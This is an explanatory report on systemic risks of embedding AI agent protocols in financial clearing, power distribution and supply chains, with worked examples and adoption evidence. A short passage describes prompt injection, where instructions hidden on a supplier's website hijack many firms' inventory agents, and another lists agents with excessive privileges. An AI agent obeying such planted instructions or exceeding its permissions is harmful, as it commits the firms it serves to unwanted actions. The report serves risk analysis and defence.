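# Risks of embedding AI protocols in financial clearing, power distribution and supply-chain coordination

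## How do clearing, power distribution and supply chains work, and where would an AI protocol sit?

Financial clearing, power distribution and supply-chain coordination all get many independent organisations to act consistently without a single owner directing them. A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers in a financial market and guarantees what each has promised the other. A power grid carries electricity from generators to homes and firms, and its operators keep production equal to consumption at every moment. A supply chain is the sequence of firms, from component maker to shop, through which a product reaches its buyer. In each system, the participants exchange messages in agreed formats and act on them in agreed ways.

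Conventional software has done much of this work for decades. AI agents are newer, and they take actions through software tools as well as producing text or predictions. Agents that deal with each other across organisations need an AI protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages, gaining permission and committing the parties they act for. The term also covers an AI-based rule that many parties use to coordinate, such as a common forecasting model that drives everyone's orders. The danger is a systemic fault, which stops or badly degrades a service for a whole system and not only for the party where it began. Whether a fault can spread that far depends largely on how each system normally works.

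### A trade through a clearing house

Many financial contracts last for months, and until they end, each side depends on the other staying solvent. *Central Counterparty Clearing* (Steigerwald, 2013), a primer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, shows how that dependence spreads. Suppose Dealer A buys 100 units from a hedge fund and sells 100 units to Dealer B. Dealer A has no net position, but if Dealer B fails, Dealer A must still buy from the hedge fund and has nobody to sell to. A chain of credit therefore links the hedge fund and Dealer B, even though they may not know of each other, and no one in the market can see the whole chain.

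A central counterparty (CCP) is a clearing house that breaks such chains by becoming buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. It usually does this through a legal process called novation. Suppose Dealer A buys 100 units from Dealer B and both submit the trade for clearing. Two new contracts immediately replace theirs: Dealer A buys 100 from the CCP, and Dealer B sells 100 to the CCP. Some CCPs instead use an "open offer" and become the counterparty to both sides at the moment they agree to the trade. Either way, the CCP has bought as much as it has sold, so price changes do not cause it losses as long as both dealers meet their obligations.

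Because the CCP is now the counterparty to every contract, it can cancel debts that run in a circle. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $80 and C owes A $60. Without a CCP, each pair of firms has only one debt between them, so they can't offset anything and the three must pay $240 in total. With a CCP, A owes $100 and is due $60, so it pays in $40. B is due $100 and owes $80, so it receives $20. C is due $80 and owes $60, so it also receives $20. The firms now pay in $40 in total instead of $240. *End of the Waterfall*, a paper on CCPs' reserves, says this multilateral netting reduces exposures provided that enough firms take part.

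The CCP protects itself with margin, collateral it collects to cover losses if a member defaults. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Skin in the Game* (2015) distinguishes two main forms. Variation margin settles gains and losses as they arise. If Dealer A bought its 100 units at $50 and the price drops to $48, Dealer A pays the CCP $200, and the CCP passes the $200 to Dealer B. Initial margin covers further losses that might arise after a failed member's last such payment, while the CCP is closing out the member's positions. International standards require it to cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of those losses. If the CCP expects to need two days, and estimates that in 99 of 100 two-day periods the price will fall by no more than $6, Dealer A must post at least $600. The estimate usually rises when prices swing more widely, so the CCP can demand the most margin when cash is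 scarce.

Central clearing also moves the margin calculation from each pair of firms to the CCP, as *End of the Waterfall* points out, and so removes a source of disputes. One formula therefore determines what every member must pay, which made a CCP's margin model a shared rule with system-wide effects long before anyone proposed putting AI into it.

Settlement is the final transfer of the cash and the traded asset. Members pay through settlement banks, and Steigerwald notes that a settlement bank may also be a clearing member and a backup lender to the CCP. One bank's trouble could then affect the CCP through several of these roles.

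Now let Dealer A default, and let the price fall a further $9 before the CCP can sell the position. The loss is $900. In the typical order that the Reserve Bank of Australia describes, often called the default waterfall, the CCP draws on these resources in turn:

1. Dealer A's own margin, $600.
2. Dealer A's contribution to a common default fund, say $100.
3. A slice of the CCP's own capital, say $50.
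4. The surviving members' contributions to the fund, which here supply the last $150.

If the fund runs out, the CCP can call on its members for more cash or pay only part of the variation margin it owes to members with gains. CCPs generally size the fund to withstand the default of their largest member, or their two largest if several countries depend on the CCP, in "extreme but plausible" conditions.

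The CCP itself contributes only a small share of the pooled money. At a number of large CCPs in 2014 and 2015, the share was between 1% and 6%; at LCH's SwapClear service, the CCP contributed £30 million and members £2,726 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia argues that a small share need not make a CCP careless, because its incentive depends on how large the contribution is relative to its own capital. The order in which contributions are used also matters. When a member of the Korean CCP KRX defaulted in December 2013, the surviving members' contributions covered the losses that exceeded the defaulter's collateral. The Korean regulator then sought a change in the law so that the CCP's capital would be used before theirs.

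Nasdaq Clearing went through the full sequence in September 2018. According to the training firm GFMI, a Norwegian trader had bet on the gap between Nordic and German power prices and could not meet the margin calls. The loss exceeded the trader's own margin and fund contribution by €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing's capital absorbed €7 million, and the other members paid €107 million for a trade they had no part in. This was conventional clearing, with no AI agent in the account, and it worked as designed because the CCP met its obligations by spreading the loss. Steigerwald argues more generally that central clearing concentrates risk as well as reducing it, and that a badly managed CCP can transmit the shocks it exists to stop.

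### Power from the transmission line to the socket

Generators feed electricity into a transmission network, which carries it over long distances at high voltage, often several hundred thousand volts, to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, and because heat loss rises with the square of the current, the loss falls to a quarter. Near towns, transformers in substations lower the voltage and pass the power to a distribution network. Its lines, called feeders, run through districts and streets, and a final transformer lowers the voltage to 230 volts for European homes or 120 volts for American ones.

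The wires store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must supply whatever consumers use, plus the energy lost on the way, at the moment it is used. When demand exceeds supply, the difference comes at first from the heavy spinning rotors in power stations, which give up some of their kinetic energy and slow down. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second (hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. A falling frequency therefore means too little supply, and a rising one means too much.

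A standard approximation gives the speed of the fall just after a shortfall begins:

rate of change of frequency ≈ f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and S the combined rating of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply that full rating. If a 1-gigawatt power station fails on a 50-hertz grid with 40 gigawatts of running generators and an H of 5 seconds, the frequency starts to drop by 50 × 1 / (2 × 5 × 40) = 0.125 hertz each second. If nothing slowed the drop, it would take eight seconds to reach 49 hertz, roughly the level at which European grids begin to cut off customers automatically. In practice, batteries and the speed governors of other power stations add power within seconds, and control-room staff or market schedules restore the reserves over the following minutes.

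Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a device in a garage can detect a power station's failure hundreds of kilometres away. Voltage varies more from place to place. It drops at the end of a long feeder when many households cook dinner at once, and rises when rooftop solar panels send power back into the local network. Distribution companies correct it with adjustable transformers and similar equipment. Voltage in one district can be too low for motors to run properly even when the grid's frequency is correct.

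Protection equipment responds to events that happen too quickly for people to handle. When a tree falls on a line, a relay, a device that measures current and voltage, detects the surge and signals a circuit breaker to open, often within about a tenth of a second. Only the customers beyond the breaker lose power. Other relays measure the grid's frequency and disconnect blocks of customers if it falls too far, to prevent a general blackout.

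Generators, batteries and large consumers have their own protection, which disconnects them before a disturbance can damage them. This can harm the grid, because a brief dip becomes a shortage if many generators disconnect during it. Grid rules therefore require ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. Relays, breakers and the control systems above them are part of operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment.

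### An order from the shop to the component maker

A shop that sells 100 electric kettles a week buys them from a distributor. The distributor buys from a kettle factory, and the factory buys thermostats from a component maker. Each purchase has a lead time, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. In this example, the lead time is two weeks for the shop, four for the distributor and ten for the factory.

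The shop needs 200 kettles to cover the two-week wait for a delivery, and it keeps another 50 as safety stock in case sales rise. It therefore orders more whenever the kettles on the shelf and on the way together fall to 250. Real firms use more refined rules, but most also rely on a demand forecast, a lead time and a margin for error, and a change in any of these affects how much they order. If the distributor warns that deliveries will take three weeks, the shop's threshold rises to 350, and it orders 100 extra kettles even though customer demand hasn't risen. When each stage of the supply chain adjusts its orders this way, the adjustments can grow larger further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

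Stocks of parts and finished goods protect a supply chain from disruption, as reserves protect a grid and margin protects a CCP. Suppose a fire stops the thermostat maker for three weeks. If the kettle factory holds two weeks' worth of thermostats, it loses one week of production. A distributor with three weeks' worth of kettles can keep the shop supplied during that week. If both firms had cut their stocks to a few days' worth to save money, the shop would run out of kettles.

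A supply chain usually has no counterpart to the CCP or the grid control room. Each firm sees little beyond its own suppliers and customers, much as the hedge fund could not see Dealer B. The thermostat maker learns about kettle sales only through the factory's orders, which arrive weeks late and partly reflect the factory's own guesses. But a supply chain allows days or weeks for a correction, while a margin call allows hours and a fault on a power line allows a fraction of a second.

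### The four layers of an AI protocol

Any interaction between AI agents involves four parts, which are worth distinguishing because a fault in each needs a different repair. The message format specifies how a request is laid out. Identity and permission determine who is asking and what that party may do. The decision rule determines which action to take in which circumstances. The model is the AI system that interprets the situation and applies or replaces the rule. In many agents it will be a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many applications are built.

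The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), requires every request to carry an identifier, a method name and, where needed, parameters. The reply repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error. Since the July 2026 version, each request must also contain everything needed to process it, so the server does not rely on earlier messages. A request that lacks a required field, such as the protocol version, is malformed, and the server must reject it. The maintainers' announcement of that version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads of the main software kits a month, so a flaw in this layer would affect many systems.

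The Model Context Protocol specification is looser on identity. A program may state its name and version with each request, but the protocol does not verify them, and the specification advises against relying on them for security. Web connections have a separate authorization framework, which implementers "should" follow but may replace with their own. The protocol does not cover the decision. Its *Architecture Overview* limits the protocol to exchanging context and leaves the use of language models to each application.

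Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card lists what an agent can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". A Message carries text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is the task's output. The protocol does not show the client which model the other agent runs or how it plans. The A2A specification treats this "opaque execution" as a guiding principle, which makes commercial sense because rival firms will not open their systems to each other. As a result, a factory whose five suppliers all run the same model cannot discover this from the protocol.

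An agent that lacks authority for a step can pause the task and ask. If the request came from another agent, that agent can pause its own task in turn, until the question reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) shows that the current draft of the Agent2Agent specification does not define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The implementer, the credential issuer or an extension must define these. Requests also have no field that names the operation, so the receiving agent infers it from the free text of the message. Two companies can therefore both comply with Agent2Agent and still disagree about whether an earlier approval covers a new order. AGNTCY builds identity tools and has an interest in the gap, but the paper quotes explicit clauses from the specification.

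Payments need tighter permission. Card systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted page, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains, and that assumption fails when an agent makes the purchase. AP2 replaces the click with signed mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment firms that it may pay for them. A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance, with conditions such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent later finds tickets and signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, and the other parties check them against the conditions.

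AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires those checks to run in deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time, and treats the agent as a potential attacker. This is a sound defence against an agent that overspends, but a weaker one against an agent that has misunderstood its user, because the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. An order for the wrong thermostats, within budget and correctly signed, would pass if the conditions did not name the part.

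All three protocols specify messages, cover permission to differing degrees, and leave the decision rule and the model to whoever builds the agent. In clearing and power, by contrast, a CCP's rulebook prescribes how much margin a position needs, and a grid code prescribes the frequency at which a generator may disconnect. An agent protocol can guarantee that an order arrives intact and comes from an authorised buyer, but still allow many authorised buyers to place the same bad order at once.

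The model layer also makes behaviour harder to predict. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, distinguishes deterministic agents, such as a heating controller, from probabilistic ones, whose actions nobody can predict. An engineer can work out what the kettle shop's reorder rule will do by reading it, but if a foundation model replaces the rule, the engineer has to run tests and estimate what the model will do.

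### One agent in each system

At a clearing member, an agent could plausibly handle margin calls. It would read the CCP's demand, check it against the firm's positions, choose which cash or securities to hand over and instruct the bank. The CCP's formula and default waterfall would not change. On a distribution network, an agent could schedule thousands of home batteries and car chargers for the company that manages them. It would plan minutes or hours ahead and would not control the relays, which must act faster than a large model can answer. In the kettle factory, an agent could monitor the stock of thermostats through MCP, negotiate with a supplier's agent through Agent2Agent and pay under an AP2-style mandate, although AP2 is currently designed for shopping, not industrial purchasing.

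| Layer | Margin agent | Battery agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | Margin calls, payment instructions | Prices, meter readings, charging schedules | Stock records, quotations, orders |
| Identity and permission | Accounts it may draw on, and up to what sum | Batteries it may control, and within what limits | Suppliers it may use, and what it may spend |
| Decision rule | Meet valid calls on time with the cheapest acceptable collateral | Charge when power is cheap, discharge when it is dear | Reorder when stock falls to forecast need plus safety stock |
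| Model | Forecasts cash needs, reads unusual notices | Forecasts prices and household demand | Forecasts demand, reads suppliers' messages |

### Three routes from a local fault to a systemic one

One mistake by one of these agents in one firm could not bring down a whole system, because the reserves can absorb a single missed margin payment, idle battery or late order. For a whole system to fail, the harm has to multiply, which can happen in three ways.

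In a common-cause failure, several parties fail together because they depend on the same faulty component. If forty clearing members used the same margin agent, and an overnight update made it misread the due date on every margin call, forty payments would fail to arrive the next morning, even if the firms had no dealings with one another. An attacker could also cause this kind of failure. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* gives the example of several businesses whose inventory agents come from one AI company. Hostile instructions hidden on a supplier's website, a technique called prompt injection, could hijack the agents at all of them.

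In contagion, one party's failure causes another's through a link between them, even if they share no component. Suppose the kettle distributor's agent pays a large invoice twice and empties the company's account. The distributor then cannot pay the factory, the factory cannot pay the thermostat maker, and the thermostat maker stops work, although only the distributor's agent was faulty. The links can be debts, deliveries or power lines. A CCP's default fund is also a link, and it cost members €107 million in 2018.

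A correlated response occurs when parties that are all working as designed react identically to one signal, and their combined reaction causes harm. Imagine 200,000 home batteries that each follow the sensible rule of charging when the price drops below a set level. When the price drops below that level at two in the morning, each battery begins to draw 5 kilowatts. Together they add 1 gigawatt of demand within seconds, an imbalance as large as the one caused by the power-station failure in the earlier calculation. An inspector who examined any one battery would find nothing wrong with it. Darius and colleagues make the same general point, that a system does not always behave well when its components do.

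The routes can combine, but they need different remedies. A faulty update might switch off a fleet of batteries (common cause), the falling frequency might trip generators that share one protection setting (correlated response), and the resulting blackout might halt a factory and then its customers (contagion). A second supplier or a staged update limits a common-cause failure. Larger stocks, more collateral or a breaker between neighbours limits contagion. Limiting a correlated response requires changing the shared rule, for example by adding a random delay for each battery or capping how fast the whole fleet may increase its demand. A second supplier or a staged update would not have helped with the batteries at two in the morning, because batteries from five manufacturers that respond to the same price signal start charging together just as one manufacturer's would.

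## How much of this coordination does AI do today?

At the end of 2026, AI mostly advises the people who run clearing, power distribution and supply chains, or prepares work for them to check. It seldom commits an organisation to anything by itself, and then usually within limits people set in advance. This matters because a bad forecast does no harm until someone acts on it. In the kettle shop, an AI that advises would give the buyer a sales forecast, one that acts after approval would draft the order and wait for the buyer to release it, and one that acts alone would send the order itself.

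Adoption figures also mix technologies of different ages. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance distinguishes three types of AI in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Classical machine learning finds patterns in past data with known outcomes, and banks have long used it to spot fraud. Generative AI produces text, code or images, usually with a foundation model that someone else trained. Agentic AI works towards a goal in several steps and changes its approach when a step fails.

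### Finance: many pilots, little in critical functions

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported "apparently limited use" of generative AI in critical functions and operations. This finding is tentative, and the FSB carried it over from its 2024 report. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes the FSB's survey of authorities, which received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most supervisors collected some data on AI adoption, but only a few asked firms how critical their AI applications were.

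The Cambridge researchers have newer and larger numbers. Of the 352 financial firms they surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 29% were piloting agents and 23% had gone further, so 52% were at least piloting them. That combined share was higher among financial technology start-ups (57%) than traditional institutions (45%), but most of the gap came from pilots. The shares that had moved past the pilot stage were almost the same, at 25% and 23%.

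These figures are consistent with the FSB's finding because most of the activity is in the back office. The most common uses of AI of any kind were process automation (79% of firms, including pilots), data visualisation (75%) and software development (75%). A bank that uses agents to write code counts as an adopter even if no agent is involved in margin payments.

The true figure for the whole industry could be above or below 52%, because the sample has opposing biases. Firms volunteered to take part and assessed themselves, so enthusiasts probably answered more often. But small firms were over-represented, and they reported less use of agents than larger firms (47% compared with 57%).

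In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but full autonomy in only 2%. AI agents have spread since then, so the fully autonomous share has probably risen. Financial market infrastructure, which includes clearing houses, had the lowest share of firms using AI, at 57%.

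Fraud detection is the main exception to the rule that AI only advises, because the model acts alone on clear cases and refers doubtful ones to a person. A typical system gives each payment a score between 0 and 1. It might block a payment that scores 0.97, send one that scores 0.80 to an investigator and let one that scores 0.10 through. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey found that 57% of firms were using or piloting AI for fraud detection, and that only fraud detection and software development had a relatively high rate of full deployment.

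There is much less public evidence about AI in clearing houses' own risk work. The closest categories in the Cambridge survey are market risk, where 131 firms were using or piloting AI, and prudential and liquidity risk, with 83. Models of this kind estimate how far prices might move or how much cash a firm might need. A clearing house could use them to advise its staff that a member may struggle to meet tomorrow's margin call, but the rulebook's formula still sets the call. Other modernisation, such as the US clearing group DTCC's move to the cloud, changes where the software runs but not who makes the decision. Researchers have also tested AI agents on payment decisions in an experiment, but not in a live system.

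### Agents in post-trade work

The clearest example of agents using a common protocol near clearing comes from post-trade operations, the checking and record-keeping that follow a trade. One of the main tasks is reconciliation, which compares two sets of records of the same transactions. Suppose Dealer A's books show a purchase of 100 units at $50 each, while its custodian, the bank that holds its assets, recorded a price of $50.50. A matching rule might accept two records if the trade number and quantity are identical and the prices differ by no more than one cent. These two records fail the test, so someone has to find out what caused the $50 difference in the total.

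Duco (2026), which sells reconciliation software, launched a platform for agents in May. It split its existing software into hundreds of functions, including data preparation, reconciliation, audit trails and mismatch handling, that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol. An agent can set up a reconciliation, but fixed rules still do the matching, which keeps the foundation model out of the step where a small arithmetic error would do the most damage. Like AP2's checks on payments, this design doesn't protect against an agent that chooses the wrong rule.

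Duco reports in its own press release that ten of its more than 200 clients use its agents in production, and that the time needed to build a new reconciliation fell from two days to four hours. The agent works for about twenty minutes of that, and people spend the rest reviewing the result, which they must approve before the agent acts. Making the agent faster could save at most another twenty minutes, so any further large saving would have to come from people checking less. The press release names none of the ten firms and gives no error rate.

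Other post-trade uses are still under debate. A settlement fail occurs when one side does not deliver the cash or the asset on the agreed day. Handling one can range from sending a reminder to borrowing the missing shares. Global Custodian's *Can AI fix settlement fails?* reports that experts at an industry conference in November 2026 disagreed about which parts of this process AI agents should handle and where people must stay in charge.

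### Power: forecasts, inspections and planning

Electricity companies used machine learning before they used agents. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities already use deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks, to forecast demand and weather and to manage tree cutting near power lines, demand response and small power sources. A demand forecast gives the control room an estimate of tomorrow's consumption for each hour, but staff and market rules determine which power stations run. Demand response, which pays customers to use less power when supply is short, is closer to coordination by AI because software may send the instruction directly to thousands of devices. Managing many household batteries as if they were one power station is also closer to coordination by AI.

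AI can also help with interconnection studies, the simulations that show whether the grid can serve a new generator or a large new customer. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts, existing demand exceeds 70 megawatts in only 50 hours a year, and a data centre wants 30. A utility that studied only the annual peak would reject the data centre or require a new line, but if it studied every hour, it might let the data centre connect at once, provided it cut its consumption during those 50 hours, about 0.6% of the year. Software can search far more combinations of hours, faults and weather than a planner could, but the utility still decides whether to offer the connection.

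New York has made the most direct attempt to find out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, and to disclose their policies for governing it. The order opened an inquiry, which Utility Dive called an audit, and contained no findings about how well the systems work. The companies must say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI and report again twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

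The order does show which uses of AI the regulators already knew about. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which involves switching power on or off. The commission was still worried about a "growing dependency" on systems that can produce false information, fail under unfamiliar conditions or give attackers a way in.

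The table lists the New York examples alongside some from elsewhere. In each case, the AI advises staff by producing information that they then use.

| Organisation | What the AI does | Stage | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Edison | Looks for equipment problems before they affect customers | In use | The utility |
| National Grid, New York | Helps find grid capacity for large new customers | In use | Regulators |
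| New York Power Authority | Analyses drone data to plan tree cutting | In use | Regulators |
| Santee Cooper, South Carolina | Forecasts, in a partnership with Google | Being introduced | Utility Dive |
| CAISO, California's grid operator | Reads reports of equipment outages for control-room staff | Pilot announced in July 2025 | *MIT Technology Review* |

Measured results are harder to find than examples of use. The consultancy EY says a storm-prediction system it developed with the utility Eversource prevented 40,000 customer outages in two months. That would be a substantial benefit, but the figure depends on an estimate of how many outages would have occurred without the system, and it comes from a firm that helped build it.

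Utilities often speak more cautiously. Nate Melby, chief information officer of Dairyland Power Cooperative, told Utility Dive that managing a complex system "is where AI could shine", which is a hope rather than a current use. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports on a panel that wanted AI to explain why it had flagged a defect before a utility sent out a crew. Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company told the same panel that utilities accept AI more readily when it helps employees than when it replaces them.

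An expert quoted in Wilden's October 2026 article, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, believed that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

A Utility Dive article on security monitoring gives the example of a utility whose network produces 10,000 suspicious events a day, which an AI tool reduces to 500 alerts for staff. People investigate those alerts, but the tool dismisses the other 9,500 events on its own, so it does more than advise. To reconstruct one dismissal, the utility would need the data the model received, the model version, the score it gave and the cut-off in force at the time. A record of the 500 alerts contains none of this for the dismissed events.

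### Supply chains: the furthest along in acting alone

Retailers and manufacturers have given software more freedom to make commitments for them, partly because a single bad order costs little and a later one can correct it. Automatic reordering is decades old, and a fixed rule like the kettle shop's needs no AI. Machine learning first improved the forecasts behind such rules. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported in *M5 accuracy competition* (2022) that the winning method in a 2020 competition using Walmart's sales records was more than 20% more accurate than the best standard statistical benchmark. The competition tested forecasts on past data, and even a better forecast only informs the decision to order.

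A later approach replaces the rule as well. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to go directly from a retailer's data to an order quantity. They first calculated what the best past orders would have been, given the demand and delivery times that followed. For example, if a warehouse ran out of kettles because a delivery took four weeks instead of two, the best order in hindsight was a larger one. The network then learned to predict these ideal orders from the information available at the time. In a field experiment at the Chinese retailer JD.com, it reduced both the cost of holding stock and the cost of running out, compared with the company's existing practice. A retailer can pass the network's suggested quantity to a buyer for approval or send it straight to the supplier.

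Walmart has used software to negotiate with suppliers because, like most large buyers, it has too many small suppliers for its staff to bargain with each one. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated discounts and payment terms with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending covered. The chatbot acted alone, but only within ranges that Walmart's buyers had set.

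This is better evidence than a vendor's announcement because it comes from the chatbot's user and includes a result that could have been disappointing. However, a Walmart executive co-wrote it, and it compares the chatbot with a target, not with human negotiators working on similar contracts. The pilot also predates today's foundation-model agents, and a person represented the supplier in every conversation. If both sides used agents, as the kettle factory and its thermostat supplier might, nobody would be there to notice a strange offer.

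### How real is the adoption?

Vendors argue that agents are about to transform this work. Nentwich (2026) makes this claim in the title of *AI Agents Signal The End of Traditional Software Interfaces in Post-Trade*, though he has a commercial interest in it as Duco's chief executive. When Duco launched its platform, he reported that clients expected agents to run a meaningful share of post-trade operations within three years.

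Several observers of the industry doubt such claims. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking reports of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because it has no clear definition and its return is hard to gauge. Official evidence supports both points. The Financial Stability Board found that authorities in different countries define AI differently, and New York's definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions towards a goal set by people. An old forecasting program and an agent that buys power could both appear as "AI" in the same inventory.

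In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of firms found the value of AI hard to measure, as did 76% of large institutions. About 40% reported higher profits from AI, while 43% reported no change. The researchers warn that the respondents were probably the people who championed AI at their firms.

Having an agent is also different from using it. In *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, Graham (2026) observes that agent features are becoming common in capital markets software and asks whether the trend can last. A supplier can add an agent to a product overnight, which gives one to every customer. Duco's own numbers suggest that few firms may be using theirs: ten out of more than 200, or less than 5%.

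Traders are sceptical for different reasons. Those interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* expect the risk of a rogue agent and the value of personal relationships to keep people in their jobs for some time. They have an interest in that answer, as Nentwich has in his, but a less involved reader could reach a similar view from how investment firms describe their own systems. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) interviewed the deputy investment chief of Acadian, an asset manager where AI already helps carry out trades under human oversight.

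The sceptics have the stronger case on autonomy. Outside fraud detection and routine purchasing, there is little public evidence of AI committing organisations without a person's approval, and the evidence for large benefits comes mostly from sellers. AI can still be influential, because a forecast that many companies rely on can shape their decisions even if people approve every one. The Financial Stability Board suggests that its members measure how far firms rely on automated decisions and how often a person is still involved. These measures would be more useful than more surveys of how many firms "use AI", which will not settle how far control has shifted.

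## How can a single AI-run coordination step fail?

An AI agent that handles a margin call, a battery schedule or a parts order has to read a message, decide what to do and act. It can go wrong at any of these points. Two guides by allied cyber agencies list the ways. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber agency wrote with partners from six other countries, covers AI in equipment such as grid controls. It names ten risks:

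| Risk | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Someone manipulates the data, model or software to cause wrong outputs or bypass safety measures |
| Poor data | Patchy or inconsistent sensor readings mislead the model |
| Drift | Conditions move away from the training data and accuracy falls |
| Opacity | Engineers cannot tell why the model gave an answer, so repairs take longer |
| False alarms | Needless warnings distract operators or stop equipment |
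| Weak audit trail | The operator cannot show a regulator how the AI reached a decision |
| Dependency | Staff overlook what the AI overlooks, and lose manual skills |
| Incompatibility | The AI and older equipment use different protocols or data formats |
| Complexity | Additional parts make faults harder to trace |
| Unreliability | The model makes bad decisions or invents plausible but false information |

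*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, faults that spread through connected agents and tools, and actions that nobody can trace or explain.

Neither guide estimates how often these failures happen, and the scenarios in the Australian-led guide are invented. The best-documented accidents involve conventional software, but they are still relevant because an AI agent would read the same kinds of message and release the same kinds of payment.

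### One message, two meanings

A message can follow its format exactly and still mean different things to its sender and receiver. Suppose a London clearing house demands a margin payment by 09:00, and the message format has no field for the time zone. An agent in Frankfurt that assumes local time pays an hour early, which does no harm, but one in New York pays five hours late, by which time the clearing house may have declared the agent's firm in default. Agents can also misinterpret units. If the kettle factory's agent orders 50 thermostats and the supplier's agent counts in boxes of 20, the factory receives 1,000 thermostats.

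Current agents seem to cope better with unfamiliar formats than with unfamiliar wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Most models did nearly as well when the researchers renamed fields, changed date formats or made tools fail. Performance suffered more when they reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, and some models were much more sensitive than others. This sensitivity is a weakness for Agent2Agent, where the receiving agent has to infer the requested operation from free text.

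The most expensive example of a double meaning did not involve AI. Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's order against the firm, traces the loss to a marker attached to certain customer orders. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. New code for the router reused the marker, which had once switched on a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened, seven servers processed the marked orders correctly, while the eighth started the old function.

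That function should have stopped trading once it had filled each customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the function. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers misread the marker too.

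In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones, but the error did not become a systemic fault, because the market kept running and Knight bore the loss. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight's parent company merged with another trading company, GETCO, the following July.

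### Conditions the model has not learned

A trained model is most reliable in conditions that resemble its training data. Suppose that in every winter on record, electricity demand rose by 100 megawatts for each degree the temperature fell. If the temperature then falls ten degrees below the record low, a model that extends this pattern will forecast 1,000 megawatts more demand than at the previous low. But heat pumps may switch to less efficient backup heaters in such cold, and the true increase could be twice as large. CISA warns that safety-related edge cases can be difficult to capture in an AI system's data, and that specialised knowledge of them has to come from the people who operate the equipment.

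Conventional software had a related problem on 14 August 2003, the day of a major North American blackout. MISO, the grid coordinator for the Midwest, used a program that worked out the state of the grid by fitting measurements to a model. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains that a mismatch between the measurements and the model first stopped the program. The analyst who fixed it forgot to switch the automatic mode back on. Later, the program could not find a solution because its model still included an Ohio power line that had failed at 14:02. These problems left MISO without effective early-warning analysis from 12:15 to 16:04.

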